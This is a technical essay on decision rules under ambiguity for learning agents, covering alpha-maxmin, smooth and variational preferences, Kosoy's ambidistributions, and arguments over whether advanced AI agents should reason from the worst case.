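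The same thing can happen under multiplier preferences. Suppose arm 1 pays 0.5, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability that is 0.9 under the agent's first hypothesis and 0.2 under its second, and otherwise pays nothing. Nature can change this probability in any round, at a penalty of θ times relative entropy. With θ = 1, arm 2 is worth about 0.84 under the first hypothesis and 0.14 under the second. To do well under the second, the agent must settle on arm 1 if arm 2 performs badly enough. But if the first hypothesis is true, nature can imitate the second whenever the agent tries arm 2. The agent then tries arm 2 so rarely that nature's average penalty per round is negligible, and the agent's policy is worth about 0.5 instead of 0.84. Trying arm 2 more often causes regret under the second hypothesis, and no policy brings the larger of the two regrets below about 0.07. This result is consistent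 with Lanzani's finding that an agent should adjust θ to past observations instead of keeping it fixed.

The smooth rule does better if the agent's second-order belief is about something that stays fixed throughout the run. Each hypothesis is then a set of precise environments with a probability for each. The class is learnable if a single plan can learn all the environments, by the earlier argument about a plan that does well everywhere.

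The outcome is different if a new distribution is drawn in every round and the agent applies its curve φ to each round separately. Suppose φ is the square root and arm 1 always pays 0.36, so it is worth 0.6 in the agent's units. Under one hypothesis, arm 2 has a one-half chance of paying 1 in every round, which makes it worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Under the other, its chance of paying 1 is either 0 or 1, with even odds in each round, which makes it worth 0.5. The agent should pull arm 2 under the first hypothesis and arm 1 under the second, but arm 2's payoffs look like fair coin tosses under both. The agent therefore can't tell the hypotheses apart, however much data it collects, and its average regret is at least 0.05 per round under one of them.

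If the agent instead applies φ to its average payoff over the whole run, the differences between rounds cancel out. Arm 2 then averages about 0.5 under either hypothesis, and the agent chooses as an expected-utility agent would.

| What we add to each hypothesis | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| A limited penalty once per run | same as maxmin |
| A penalty in every round | not learnable in general |
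| A belief about a distribution that stays fixed | learnable if one plan can learn all the environments |
| A belief about a new distribution each round, with φ applied to each round | not learnable in general |
| A belief about a new distribution each round, with φ applied to the long-run average | same as expected utility |

A designer could also build a smooth rule from the credal set alone by treating every average payoff between a policy's worst and best cases as equally likely. The average of φ over that range never falls when either end rises, so the argument for bandits applies and the rule passes there. But the agent's belief about nature would depend on which policy it was evaluating, whereas Klibanoff and colleagues use one belief for all options.

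## Rewriting other attitudes as worst-case reasoning

An agent's choices depend on both its beliefs and its decision rule, so a designer can sometimes get the effect of a new rule by changing the beliefs. Kosoy found a way to do this for alpha-maxmin by shrinking the credal set, which produces a maxmin agent that always chooses an option the alpha-maxmin agent also ranks best. Where such conversions work, a theory of maxmin agents also covers agents with other attitudes.

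### Shrinking the credal set

Suppose an alpha-maxmin agent has credal set C and values options by V. Let f* be the option it ranks best, and let P* be the distribution in C that gives f* its highest expected payoff. Now mix every distribution in C with P*:

C* = { α · P + (1 − α) · P* : P in C }

A maxmin agent with the set C* values an option f at

W(f) = α · min { E(f, P) : P in C } + (1 − α) · E(f, P*)

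The alpha-maxmin value V(f) has the same first term, but its second term uses the distribution most favourable to f itself. So W(f) is never higher than V(f), and the two are equal for f*. This gives

W(f) ≤ V(f) ≤ V(f*) = W(f*)

and f* is therefore also best under maxmin with the set C*. If some other option g ties with f* under W, both inequalities must hold as equalities for g, so alpha-maxmin ranks g best too.

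Suppose the safe option pays 0.5 and the risky one has a chance of success between 0.2 and 0.9. With α = 0.5, the agent values the risky option at 0.55 and takes it. Moving every chance halfway toward 0.9, the most favourable one, changes the interval to 0.55 to 0.9. The risky option's worst case is then 0.55, so a maxmin agent also takes it. The interval would stay the same with α = 1. With α = 0, it would shrink to the single value 0.9, and the pure optimist would become an expected-utility agent with an optimistic belief.

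### What the new beliefs depend on

The shrunken set depends on what the agent is offered and what it wants. Suppose the same agent is instead offered a choice between a sure 0.4 and a bet with a payoff of 1 if the risky option fails. It values the bet at 0.45 and accepts it. The most favourable distribution is now a 0.2 chance of success, so the interval becomes 0.2 to 0.55. The two intervals share only the value 0.55, although between the two offers the agent has learned nothing about the chance of success.

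In this case a single belief, a 0.55 chance of success, would explain both choices. But sometimes no fixed credal set can explain an agent's choices. In the earlier three-colour urn example, the agent with α = 3/4 values bets on red and on black at 0.25 each, but an even mixture of them at 0.125. If we offer it a choice between a sure 0.2 and each of these in turn, it takes both bets but refuses the mixture. A maxmin agent that values each bet above 0.2 must also value the mixture above 0.2, whatever its credal set.

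The method also saves no work, because the designer has to solve the alpha-maxmin problem to find f* before constructing the new beliefs.

For an agent that learns by acting, the options are policies, and each distribution describes how nature behaves over a whole run. In the earlier bandit, where arm 1 always paid 0.6 and nature decided whether arm 2 paid 1 or 0, the best policy for α = 1/2 was to pull arm 2 until it first failed to pay, then switch to arm 1. The rewritten hypothesis adds a fair coin toss before the first round. If the coin lands heads, arm 2 pays 1 every time; otherwise nature chooses what arm 2 pays. Under maxmin, the policy is worth (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, the same as before.

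The inequality above also relates the two kinds of regret:

V(f*) − V(f) ≤ W(f*) − W(f)

An agent whose maxmin regret vanishes under all the rewritten hypotheses therefore has vanishing alpha-maxmin regret under the originals. But the rewritten hypotheses may be harder to learn. For example, the earlier problem with two rooms and two unlabelled buttons was learnable under maxmin but not under alpha-maxmin for any α below 1, so its rewritten version must be unlearnable even for a maxmin agent.

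### Simplicity priors

Kosoy argues that the change in beliefs matters little if the agent starts with a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A common version halves the weight for each additional bit. A program can calculate C* from C, the payoffs, the options and α. If the last three are simple, the description of C* needs to be only slightly longer than that of C. If it is 10 bits longer, C* still has at least 1/1,024 of the weight of C. Kosoy concludes that the two attitudes are essentially equivalent in this case, provided α is not too small. With a small α the rewritten sets are much narrower, and with complicated payoffs the prior becomes biased. Kosoy suggests that even such a biased prior may be worth considering.

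One commenter concluded that the argument shows simplicity priors resemble, or even justify, rules like Hurwicz's, rather than that maxmin is fundamental. Kosoy replied that the argument shows only that someone who already accepts the Hurwicz rule can convert it to maxmin, and that this conversion carries little penalty under a simplicity prior. It was never meant to justify the Hurwicz rule itself. As a reason to accept that rule, Kosoy offered that at least nobody can accuse it of a bias toward pessimism.

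I think the commenter is right that converting one description into another cannot show which is fundamental. But the conversion does give someone who prefers the Hurwicz rule a reason to care about maxmin theorems.

Simplicity priors can also contain ambiguity. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns with such a prior. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities they give to complete histories add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter argue that treating the missing probability as total ignorance is just as natural as treating it as a chance of death. They calculate the agent's expected payoff with Choquet integrals, which average payoffs when probabilities need not add up. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1, and a hypothesis gives probability 0.9 to histories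 worth 1 and leaves 0.1 unassigned. The value is 0.9 if the agent assumes the worst about the missing part and 1 if it assumes the best. AIXI's usual valuation is a special case of this approach, but they find that the most general valuations under the death interpretation are not Choquet integrals of this kind.

### Penalties as added constants

Variational preferences are easier to convert, because they already take a minimum. We can store the penalty in the belief as a list of pairs (P, c(P)). Each entry in a general infra-Bayesian belief already pairs a set of weights on outcomes with a constant, like the offsets of Aryal and colleagues' agent. If the weights in each entry add up to 1 and the constants can be positive, the belief represents variational preferences. A credal set is the special case where every constant is zero.

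Suppose the penalty is 0.4 for a 0.2 chance of success and falls in a straight line to zero for a 0.9 chance. Only the two ends matter:

| Chance of success | Constant | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Lowest value | | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The exponential smooth rule fits the same format, because its values match those of multiplier preferences over the two cases.

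The constants can make a partial bet the best choice. Kosoy points out that when payoffs are linear in money, an agent with only a credal set never does better by making a partial bet than by betting either everything or nothing. But if the penalty at the unfavourable end is 0.1, and the agent puts a share x of its money in the risky option and the rest in the safe one, the portfolio is worth 0.5 plus the lower of 0.4x and 0.1 − 0.3x, which is highest when x is 1/7.

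One objection is that such constants only rationalize the agent's behavior, but its beliefs should reflect facts. Suppose every second bit in a sequence comes from a fair coin, and another agent chooses the remaining bits, perhaps with a slight preference for 1. A risk-averse bettor might bet a little on 1. We could find constants that produce this bet, but it is unclear what we would learn from them about the other agent.

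Kosoy's answer is that a credal set makes a sharp claim, that the true distribution lies inside it, while a belief with constants makes a fuzzy one. Under maxmin, the agent receives at least an option's value in expectation if the claim is true. With penalties, the guarantee weakens as the true distribution becomes less plausible:

E(f, P) ≥ V(f) − c(P)

In the table, the risky option is worth 0.6. The agent can therefore count on at least 0.6 if the chance of success is 0.9, but only 0.2 if the chance is 0.2.

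This gives the constants a clear meaning, but they are still amounts of payoff. If we doubled every payoff, the same constants would matter half as much, so they cannot describe only the world. For the sequence of bits, a better solution is to let the agent learn. It can hold one hypothesis under which the bits are biased toward 1 and another that does not constrain them, bet on 1 occasionally, and stop if it keeps losing.

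### Ambidistributions and the dual self

Any belief made of weights and constants produces a liking for hedges, because the agent takes a minimum over all the entries. To include alpha-maxmin without changing the beliefs for each decision, Kosoy defines a wider class of valuations. An ambidistribution Q assigns a value to every option and satisfies three conditions:

- if f pays at least as much as g in every state, then Q(f) ≥ Q(g);
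- multiplying every payoff by the same nonnegative number multiplies the value by that number;
- adding the same amount to every payoff adds that amount to the value.

Kosoy represents each ambidistribution by a collection Φ of credal sets:

Q(f) = max over sets C in Φ of min { E(f, P) : P in C }

The maximum can represent whatever the agent controls, and the minimum whatever nature controls. The value of a zero-sum game has this form, and so does the best worst-case value an agent can achieve by choosing its policy.

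For the alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.5, the collection contains every interval we get by shrinking the range 0.2–0.9 halfway toward one of its members. These intervals run from 0.2–0.55 to 0.55–0.9. A bet on success gets its highest value from 0.55–0.9, and a bet on failure from 0.2–0.55. Kosoy's reduction produced the same two sets for those bets.

Kosoy expected a similar reduction to maxmin to work for every ambidistribution, and the proof is just as short. It uses the set in Φ that gives the best option, f*, its highest worst case. A maxmin agent with that set values f* at Q(f*) and every other option f at no more than Q(f), so it also ranks f* best. The maxmin agent's belief again depends on which option is best.

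Economists derived the same class of valuations from axioms about preference. In *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022) start from Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin and drop uncertainty aversion, the axiom that requires a liking for hedges. They prove that an agent satisfies the remaining axioms exactly when it values options by a maximum of minimums, as in Kosoy's formula. Economists call such preferences invariant biseparable. The paper describes the formula as a game between two selves, in which Optimism picks a credal set from the collection and Pessimism then picks the worst distribution in that set. Every collection of credal sets gives preferences that satisfy the axioms, whereas in Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci's earlier formula only some choices of the varying weight do.

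The overlap between the sets determines how much the agent likes hedges. Suppose the agent finds k options equally good, and some mixture of them gives a sure payoff. Chandrasekher and colleagues show that the agent always finds this mixture at least as good as the options exactly when every k sets in the collection share a distribution. For alpha-maxmin, this holds for all credal sets only if α is at least 1 − 1/k, so an agent with α = 3/4 satisfies the condition for up to four options.

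This explains why it preferred the known urn with two colours and the unknown urn with ten. For each colour, its collection includes a set of distributions that all give that colour a probability of at least 1/4. With two colours, some distributions belong to both sets. With ten, no distribution belongs to all the sets, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

The class also includes rules that alpha-maxmin cannot reproduce. Some investors dislike ambiguity about foreign stocks but like it about domestic ones, which they feel they understand. Alpha-maxmin cannot represent this pattern, because a single α determines whether the agent likes or dislikes ambiguity for every event. In an example from *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025), two unknown chances, b and g, each lie between 0 and 1/2. One credal set fixes b at 1/4 and leaves g open, and the other fixes g at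 1/4 and leaves b open. Options with expected payoffs of 50 + 200b and 50 + 200g are each worth 100, because Optimism can choose the set that fixes the relevant chance. An even mixture of the two is worth only 75, because either set leaves one chance open.

### Rewriting before or after an observation

The order of operations matters when the agent receives information. Suppose a credal set for the colour of a ball consists of two priors and all mixtures of them. Prior A gives red 0.1, blue 0.1 and yellow 0.8, while prior B gives red 0.6, blue 0 and yellow 0.4. The agent has α = 1/2 and learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red becomes 0.5 under A and 1 under B. If the agent updates both priors and then applies alpha-maxmin, it values a bet on red at 0.75.

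Suppose the agent first converts its attitude into a collection of sets and then updates each one. For a bet on red, the best set runs from an even mixture of A and B to B. The mixture gives red 0.35 and blue 0.05, so after the news the chance of red is 0.35/0.4, and the bet is worth 0.875. This figure is higher because B made the news three times as likely as A did, so updating the mixture gives B three times as much weight as A.

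Chandrasekher and colleagues favour the second method. If the agent updates the set and keeps α fixed, two alpha-maxmin models that describe the same preferences can lead to different choices after the update. Updating every set in the collection avoids this problem, although the resulting preferences need not have the alpha-maxmin form. The agent may still abandon its earlier plan unless the sets satisfy a version of the rectangularity condition.

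### Which claims have proofs

Different collections can give every option the same value. In the example with α = 0.5, the intervals 0.2–0.55 and 0.55–0.9 are enough to determine the value of every bet. If we pick one number from each, 0.55 always lies between them or equals one of them. A bet's worst case over any other interval that contains 0.55, such as 0.4–0.7, is therefore never higher than the higher of its worst cases over the two original intervals, so adding that interval changes no values. Kosoy adds all such redundant sets to the collection and claims that each ambidistribution then corresponds to exactly one collection.

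Kosoy presented the theory of ambidistributions with the caution that not all the proofs were written out. Some of the claims now have proofs from other sources:

| Kosoy's claim | Proof |
|---|---|
| Alpha-maxmin reduces to maxmin on a shrunken set | the inequality above |
| Every ambidistribution is a maximum of minimums | Chandrasekher and colleagues for finitely many states; *Decision Making under Uncertainty* for infinitely many |
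| Each ambidistribution has exactly one collection that includes all redundant sets | no detailed proof, but Chandrasekher and colleagues prove a similar result using half-spaces |
| Ambidistributions can describe a process step by step, with a well-defined limit as patience grows | no detailed proof |
| A class of finite problems is learnable if no move ever reduces what the agent can secure in the long run, whatever its payoffs | no detailed proof |

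The last claim would matter most for learning, because it states the absence of traps in a form that allows for ambiguity.

### Where smooth preferences fall outside

Most smooth rules are not ambidistributions. The exponential rule fails the second condition because its choices depend on the scale of payoffs. Other curves can fail the third because their choices can change when a constant is added to every payoff. With φ(x) = √x and even odds on the two cases, the risky option is as good as a sure 0.487, so the agent prefers the safe 0.5. If we add 1 to every payoff, the risky option is as good as a sure 1.530, so the agent prefers it to the safe option, which now pays 1.5. Only a straight line satisfies both conditions in general, and it gives expected utility.

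Chandrasekher and colleagues extend the dual-self form in two steps. In the first, Optimism chooses a penalty function instead of a credal set, which gives variational preferences without the taste for hedging. In the second, the value under each distribution can be a more general function of expected payoff, which makes the class wide enough to include smooth preferences. *Supplement to "Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences"* (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues, 2022) contains both proofs.

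Smooth rules with a concave φ can still take the general infra-Bayesian form if the slope of φ is bounded. A concave curve is the lowest of its tangent lines, so we can replace φ by a minimum over straight lines, each with a slope and a constant. For the square root, the relevant tangents at 0.2 and 0.9 give a weight of 0.559 to the unfavourable case and 0.264 to the favourable one, with a constant of 0.349. The risky option's value is then

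0.559 · 0.2 + 0.264 · 0.9 + 0.349 ≈ 0.698

which equals the average of √0.2 and √0.9. The safe option is worth √0.5, or about 0.707, so the agent still declines the risk. But the weights add up to only 0.823, and they come from the slope of φ as well as from the second-order belief. The agent's taste and its opinion about the two cases are now part of the same numbers, so the rewriting gives up the separation that made the smooth rule attractive to Klibanoff and colleagues.

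## Judging the argument for worst-case reasoning in AI agents

Someone who thinks that advanced AI agents should use maxmin could argue as follows:

1. An advanced agent cannot have a complete model of its world, which includes people and other agents.
2. Its hypotheses must therefore be imprecise.
3. A rational attitude toward ambiguity should allow the agent to learn.
4. Few attitudes do.
5. So the agent should reason from the worst case.

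Kosoy defends the first two steps and uses the third as a test. About the conclusion, Kosoy claims only that maxmin would gain a new justification if no interesting alternative turned out to be learnable.

An argument from learnability would assume only that a rational agent should be able to profit from experience. The usual justifications rely on other assumptions. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms include a preference for hedging, so they won't persuade someone who lacks that preference. Grünwald and Halpern describe a game in which a bookie chooses a distribution from the credal set before the agent moves. The equilibrium of this game leads the agent to worst-case reasoning, but this justification assumes that the agent has an opponent.

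### Can an agent model its whole world?

An agent has to work with many hypotheses at once, so each must take less computation than the agent itself. Kosoy concludes on the podcast AXRP that an agent is too big to fit into its own hypotheses. Self-reference is another problem, because an agent that could read a prediction of its next move could do the opposite.

The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* lists four situations where this matters for AI. The physical world is too complex to describe exactly. An AI's hardware and code are part of that world, and something may alter them. An agent that modifies itself needs a model of itself. When several agents model each other, some of their models must be imperfect. For example, if a predictor has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of the predictor, because that model would contain a perfect model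 of Bob himself.

Kosoy and Pathak also raise the "grain of truth" problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a known game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, so if Bob chooses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him may be false. A construction called reflective oracles lets agents include each other among their hypotheses, but Kosoy considers it fragile because the agents must agree in advance on details such as their priors.

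A learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it cannot compute. One commenter on the essay gives the example of two functions on graphs. The first returns the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the second returns the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but one query is enough to tell which function is producing the answers. For a graph of ten points that are all connected to each other, the first returns 10 and the second returns 1. Someone replying to the comment accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and considers it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the real universe.

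This is a good argument that an agent's models will be wrong, but wrong models can still be useful. The essay describes an agent that believes a coin has a fixed, unknown bias, when the flips actually follow a pattern. If heads and tails alternate, the agent's forecast settles near one half, which is a reasonable approximation. If the runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the agent ends each run by giving a probability of about two thirds to an outcome that won't occur at all in the next run. Whether an incomplete model does serious harm therefore depends on the environment.

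### Do the hypotheses have to be imprecise?

On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence in which every second bit is 0 and the others may follow no computable pattern. An imprecise hypothesis can state this rule and leave the other bits open, but a precise hypothesis, or any average of precise hypotheses, has to give probabilities for those bits too. A real agent can use only probabilities it can compute, so Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as dogmatically believing that the world has low computational complexity.

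But a Bayesian with a broad enough prior can still learn the rule. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved this for a version of Solomonoff induction, which considers all computable hypotheses and favours simple ones. Their version comes to predict the bits that follow the rule with near certainty, whatever the other bits do. They left open whether its forecast probability of a 0 would converge to 0.8 if each of the rule-following bits were instead 0 with probability 0.8.

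Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. Kosoy argues that to justify a computable version, we would have to assume that the universe is simple and easy to compute, which is false. With imprecise hypotheses, we need to assume only that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can exploit.

A betting game in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* involves an opponent. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega, which is good at foreseeing both the answers and the player's bets, chooses which question to ask. The player can decline to bet, or can bet on an answer to win $1.10 or lose $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet does not affect the answer and expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, so he wins only when he would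 be right on both, a quarter of the time. His expected result is

¼ · 1.10 − ¾ · 1 = −0.475

or a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way in which Omega might choose the question. Her worst case from betting is negative, so she declines.

If the questions came up at random, Ingrid would give up 5 cents a round. She could avoid this in a long series by also holding the hypothesis that the choice is random, and betting until her losses were evidence against it. Bob could also protect himself if his prior included the hypothesis that he wins only a quarter of his bets. The essay's objection is that he would then have to believe in an odd causal structure, in which his own bet affects the answer, but that belief would still stop his losses against this Omega. A cleverer opponent could keep changing its pattern in ways that none of Bob's hypotheses described,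 and an imprecise hypothesis would then give Ingrid a guarantee that Bob lacked.

The case for imprecise hypotheses is therefore strongest when the environment contains other capable agents. A broad precise prior may do well enough in an environment that is complicated but has no such agents.

### Should an agent's attitude depend on what it can learn?

The third step is open to objection because an agent can have reasonable preferences even in a world where it cannot learn how to satisfy them. In the heaven-and-hell environments, for example, no attitude allows learning, but this gives the agent no reason to stop preferring heaven. The preferences of the earlier agent, which added two worst cases and could not learn its bandit problem, may also be reasonable.

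A defender can reply that no attitude succeeds in the heaven-and-hell problem but some do in the bandit problem, so failure in the bandit problem must be due to the decision rule. This is a good reason for a designer to choose a rule that lets the agent learn when nothing else depends on the choice.

Sometimes the environment can respond to a fact that the agent never observes. As the earlier example with a hidden coin toss showed, an agent may then add two worst cases because it is unsure what its payoff is. An AI assistant would be in this position if it could never find out which of two things its user cares about, but other agents knew and could act on that knowledge. Its designer could make the problem learnable by assuming that nature cannot respond to what the user wants, but that assumption would be false, because the other agents can.

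Kosoy has discussed a similar question about goals. Another researcher asked about an agent that only wants a button to be pressed at some point, however late. No finite record could show that this goal had failed, yet a person might have it. Kosoy was sceptical of such goals and trusted a general theory of rationality more than any detailed claim about human values. If the best theory restricted what agents could want, Kosoy would try to describe human values within those limits, while checking whether extending the theory could relax them. This approach is reasonable for developing a theory of ideal agents but riskier for designing a system that serves people, because their wishes may not fit the theory.

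### Does learnability single out maxmin?

So far, requiring that an agent be able to learn its environment doesn't single out worst-case reasoning. In bandits, the Hurwicz rule, optimism and some rules that belong to neither family also meet this requirement. Whether it singles out worst-case reasoning in problems with several states is still unknown.

Kosoy has a separate argument that would exclude optimists and Hurwicz agents. Its premise is that a system with as much influence as possible should leave no more than it must to chance or to nature. Suppose one option gives a known 0.5 chance of some outcome, and another gives a chance anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. A Hurwicz agent with α = 1/2 that wants the outcome values the second option at 0.55 and takes it, so it leaves to nature a probability that it could have fixed at 0.5. Kosoy concludes that influential agents should be pessimistic.

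This argument does not lead to maxmin alone. In Kosoy's example, a system can choose between three ranges for the chance of an event:

| Range | Lowest chance that the event happens | Lowest chance that it does not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The narrowest range leaves the least to nature, so an influential system may choose it. But a maxmin agent never strictly prefers it to both of the others. The agent is indifferent between the last two ranges if it wants the event, and between the first and the last if it wants to prevent the event. An agent that adds the two worst cases strictly prefers the narrowest range, but rules of that kind are not learnable in general.

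Kosoy conjectures that influential systems choose by an average of worst cases, or come arbitrarily close to doing so. Ordinary maxmin is the simplest such rule. If the conjecture is true, learnability might exclude the more complicated rules, and the two arguments together would support maxmin better than either does alone. But making that combined argument would require proving the conjecture and answering Kosoy's question about which rules are learnable.

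### What happens when there are traps?

Kosoy acknowledges on AXRP that learning guarantees usually assume the agent can reverse its mistakes. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy assigns traps, which are mistakes the agent can't reverse, to a separate line of research on "metacognitive agents". That research is also meant to explain how agents reason about logic and about their own thinking.

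Without that assumption, the argument is much weaker, because no attitude passes the test in problems like heaven and hell. The learning algorithms may even make matters worse, because they are optimistic and so try any action that might turn out to be the best. This does little harm when the agent can stop after a few bad rounds, but it could be fatal when the agent can't recover from the first one.

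The argument still applies where someone else removes the traps. A designer can restart a simulation, restore files from a backup, or require a person's approval for anything irreversible. Within those limits, the agent can learn by trial and error.

### How weak are the guarantees?

David Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesian performance guarantees and found them better than those of classical theory but still weak. For example, he shows that imprecise hypotheses do not necessarily rule out the earlier agent's habit of taking a bad action for as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1.

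Suppose the agent loses 10 whenever it observes a 1, and loses 1 more whenever it takes the bad action. Each hypothesis gives a range for the chance of a 1. If nature cannot make a 1 almost certain, a long alternation between 0s and 1s is very unlikely. If it can, the agent loses more when every round shows a 1 (10 a round) than when the observations alternate and it takes the bad action (an average of 5 + 1 = 6 a round). In both cases, taking the bad action during a long alternation adds almost nothing to the agent's worst-case loss, so an agent with low regret can still have this habit.

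A richer class of hypotheses helps. Matolcsi considers a sequence that has a 1 at every position not divisible by a square number above 1, and a 0 elsewhere. No hypothesis in the class describes the whole sequence, but under one of them, positions divisible by 4 or 9 always have a 0 and the rest are left open. Nature can then show a 1 at two thirds of positions, and the agent loses 6.67 a round. If nature instead produces the actual sequence, it shows a 1 about 60.8 percent of the time, and the agent loses 6.08 a round, or 7.08 if the sequence also triggers the bad action. Nature would therefore do more harm by triggering the bad action than by showing as many 1s as it can, so an agent with low regret cannot have the habit. Classical theory gives no such guarantee when the sequence is outside the agent's class.

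In general, the agent is protected only if some hypothesis explains most of its good luck. Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The rain stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If these pleasures outweigh the pain of a burn and no hypothesis explains them, the agent cannot be facing the worst case, because in the worst case they would not have happened. Its worst-case guarantee then does not constrain what it does next, and it might touch the stove.

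Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis implied a benefit from doing so. With a rich enough prior, such a hypothesis may always exist, so even a good agent may have to touch the stove occasionally. Matolcsi accepts that some exploration is unavoidable, but still finds it strange that a change in the weather could remove a guarantee about stoves.

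He also considered adding hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. If each limit applies to a fixed period, such as 100 rounds, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck can violate every limit. A limit on the agent's whole life does not work either, because the hypothesis would then depend on the agent's patience. To test the claim that a stove will start turning things to gold halfway through the agent's life, the agent would have to keep touching the stove for half its life.

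Matolcsi suspects that an infra-Bayesian agent would need unrealistically detailed hypotheses to work well. If so, imprecise hypotheses only partly solve the problem of modelling the world.

### Does every option look terrible?

A participant in a forum debate about imprecise probabilities objected that if an agent's credal set is wide enough to be useful, every option has a disastrous worst case, and maxmin just picks the least catastrophic one. The same critic objected that the maximality rule makes almost everything permissible because, like Bewley's rule, it ranks one option above another only if the first is better under every distribution. A defender of imprecise beliefs replied that the fault may lie with a moral theory that weighs all consequences into the distant future.

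The forum essay *a note against the maximality rule* describes an agent whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. If a pause either helps or harms by one unit, its expected effect is between −0.1 and 0.3, so maximality permits both pausing and not pausing.

Whether maxmin recommends a pause depends on what the agent treats as known. If it knows the outcome without a pause, it will not pause, because pausing loses 0.1 in the worst case. If it knows the outcome with a pause, it will pause, because the expected effect of going without one is between −0.3 and 0.1. In reality the agent knows neither outcome, and both could be terrible. Minimax regret recommends a pause whichever outcome is treated as known, because the largest shortfall is 0.1 with a pause and 0.3 without one.

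Kosoy responds to the general objection by saying that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot know. It has a prior over many hypotheses and takes the worst case within each one. For example, one hypothesis may be that the agent's chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds is below some limit. The agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly.

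A related discussion with Alex Appel shows how the prior helps. Suppose an agent is playing a two-lever bandit, and a meteor might smash through the ceiling at any moment. Appel assigns 95 percent probability to the hypothesis that the game is normal and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case for either lever is death, so it does not affect the choice between them. The same would be true of a hypothesis under which the agent experiences bliss whatever it does.

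The other participant pointed out that some actions, such as saying goodbye to loved ones, would still be worth something if a meteor were coming. Appel agreed that an agent with complete ambiguity about the meteor would spend a lot of time on goodbyes, but an agent that gave the meteor hypothesis a small probability would change its behavior only when this cost very little. The payoffs in this table illustrate the difference:

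| Action | Game is normal | Worst case if anything can happen | With 95% and 5% weights | Lowest of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the better lever | 0.60 | 0 | 0.570 | 0 |
| Pull the worse lever | 0.50 | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Phone parents, then pull the better lever | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.576 | 0.30 |
| Spend the day on goodbyes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.398 | 0.35 |

The agent with a prior makes a short phone call and then plays, while the agent that takes the worst case over both hypotheses spends the day saying goodbye.

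This answers the objection that every option must look terrible, but it makes the agent partly Bayesian. Its choices depend on which uncertainties it describes with probabilities and which it leaves to nature, a division the forum critic considered philosophically unsatisfying. In a learnable class, the prior's exact weights don't matter in the long run, as long as every hypothesis has some weight. But the agent may get only one chance with a danger like the meteor, so the weights can determine what it does. Some dangers also don't fit clearly on either side of Kosoy's distinction. For example, an agent could learn that an unfamiliar mushroom is deadly by eating it, but it would then be unable to use that knowledge.

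How bad the worst case looks also depends on how much freedom nature has. Kosoy and Pathak mention research on online learning where the opponent may choose any distribution that does not put too much probability in a small region. This restriction makes learning as easy as with data from a fixed distribution.

### How do the alternatives compare?

A Bayesian with a broad prior does not need to separate what is knowable from what is not. The forum critic also favours expected utility because other rules can make an agent pass up money. Take Ellsberg's unknown urn and the earlier contract, under which a fair coin decides the winning colour after the draw. Suppose a second fair coin decides whether the agent can swap the contract for a bet on red plus a cent or for a bet on black plus a cent. A maxmin agent that decides after seeing this second coin keeps the contract either way. Always taking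 the bet would have given it the same one-half chance of winning and an extra cent. This is a criticism of re-planning, because a maxmin agent that commits to a plan before the second coin is tossed takes the bet.

A broad prior does not protect an agent from every failure when the true environment is outside its class. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent takes a low-reward action until round 1,000, it will get 1,000 good rounds. The promise is false, and a new one follows with ten times the delay and ten times the reward. With a contrived prior, a patient Bayesian can keep taking the low-reward action for about 18 percent of its expected lifetime. An infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior could also be misled, and Matolcsi thinks a simplicity prior might help both.

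A designer can also make no assumptions about the environment and ask only that the agent do about as well as the best policy in a fixed set. As the combination-lock example showed, this can take far too much data in problems with several steps. It is possible in bandits, but Kosoy and Pathak note that regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. With a million policies, reducing average regret to 0.01 per round would take about ten billion rounds, ignoring constants. These guarantees suit a designer who has a short list of good policies and wants to find the best one.

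Minimax regret is less pessimistic than maxmin because it also counts missed opportunities, but Kosoy points out that we can rewrite it as maxmin with added constants. For each distribution, we subtract the payoff of the best available option. In the earlier choice between a safe 0.5 and a risky option with a 0.2 or 0.9 chance of success, this gives:

| Chance of success | Constant | Safe option | Risky option |
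|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Lowest value | | −0.4 | −0.3 |

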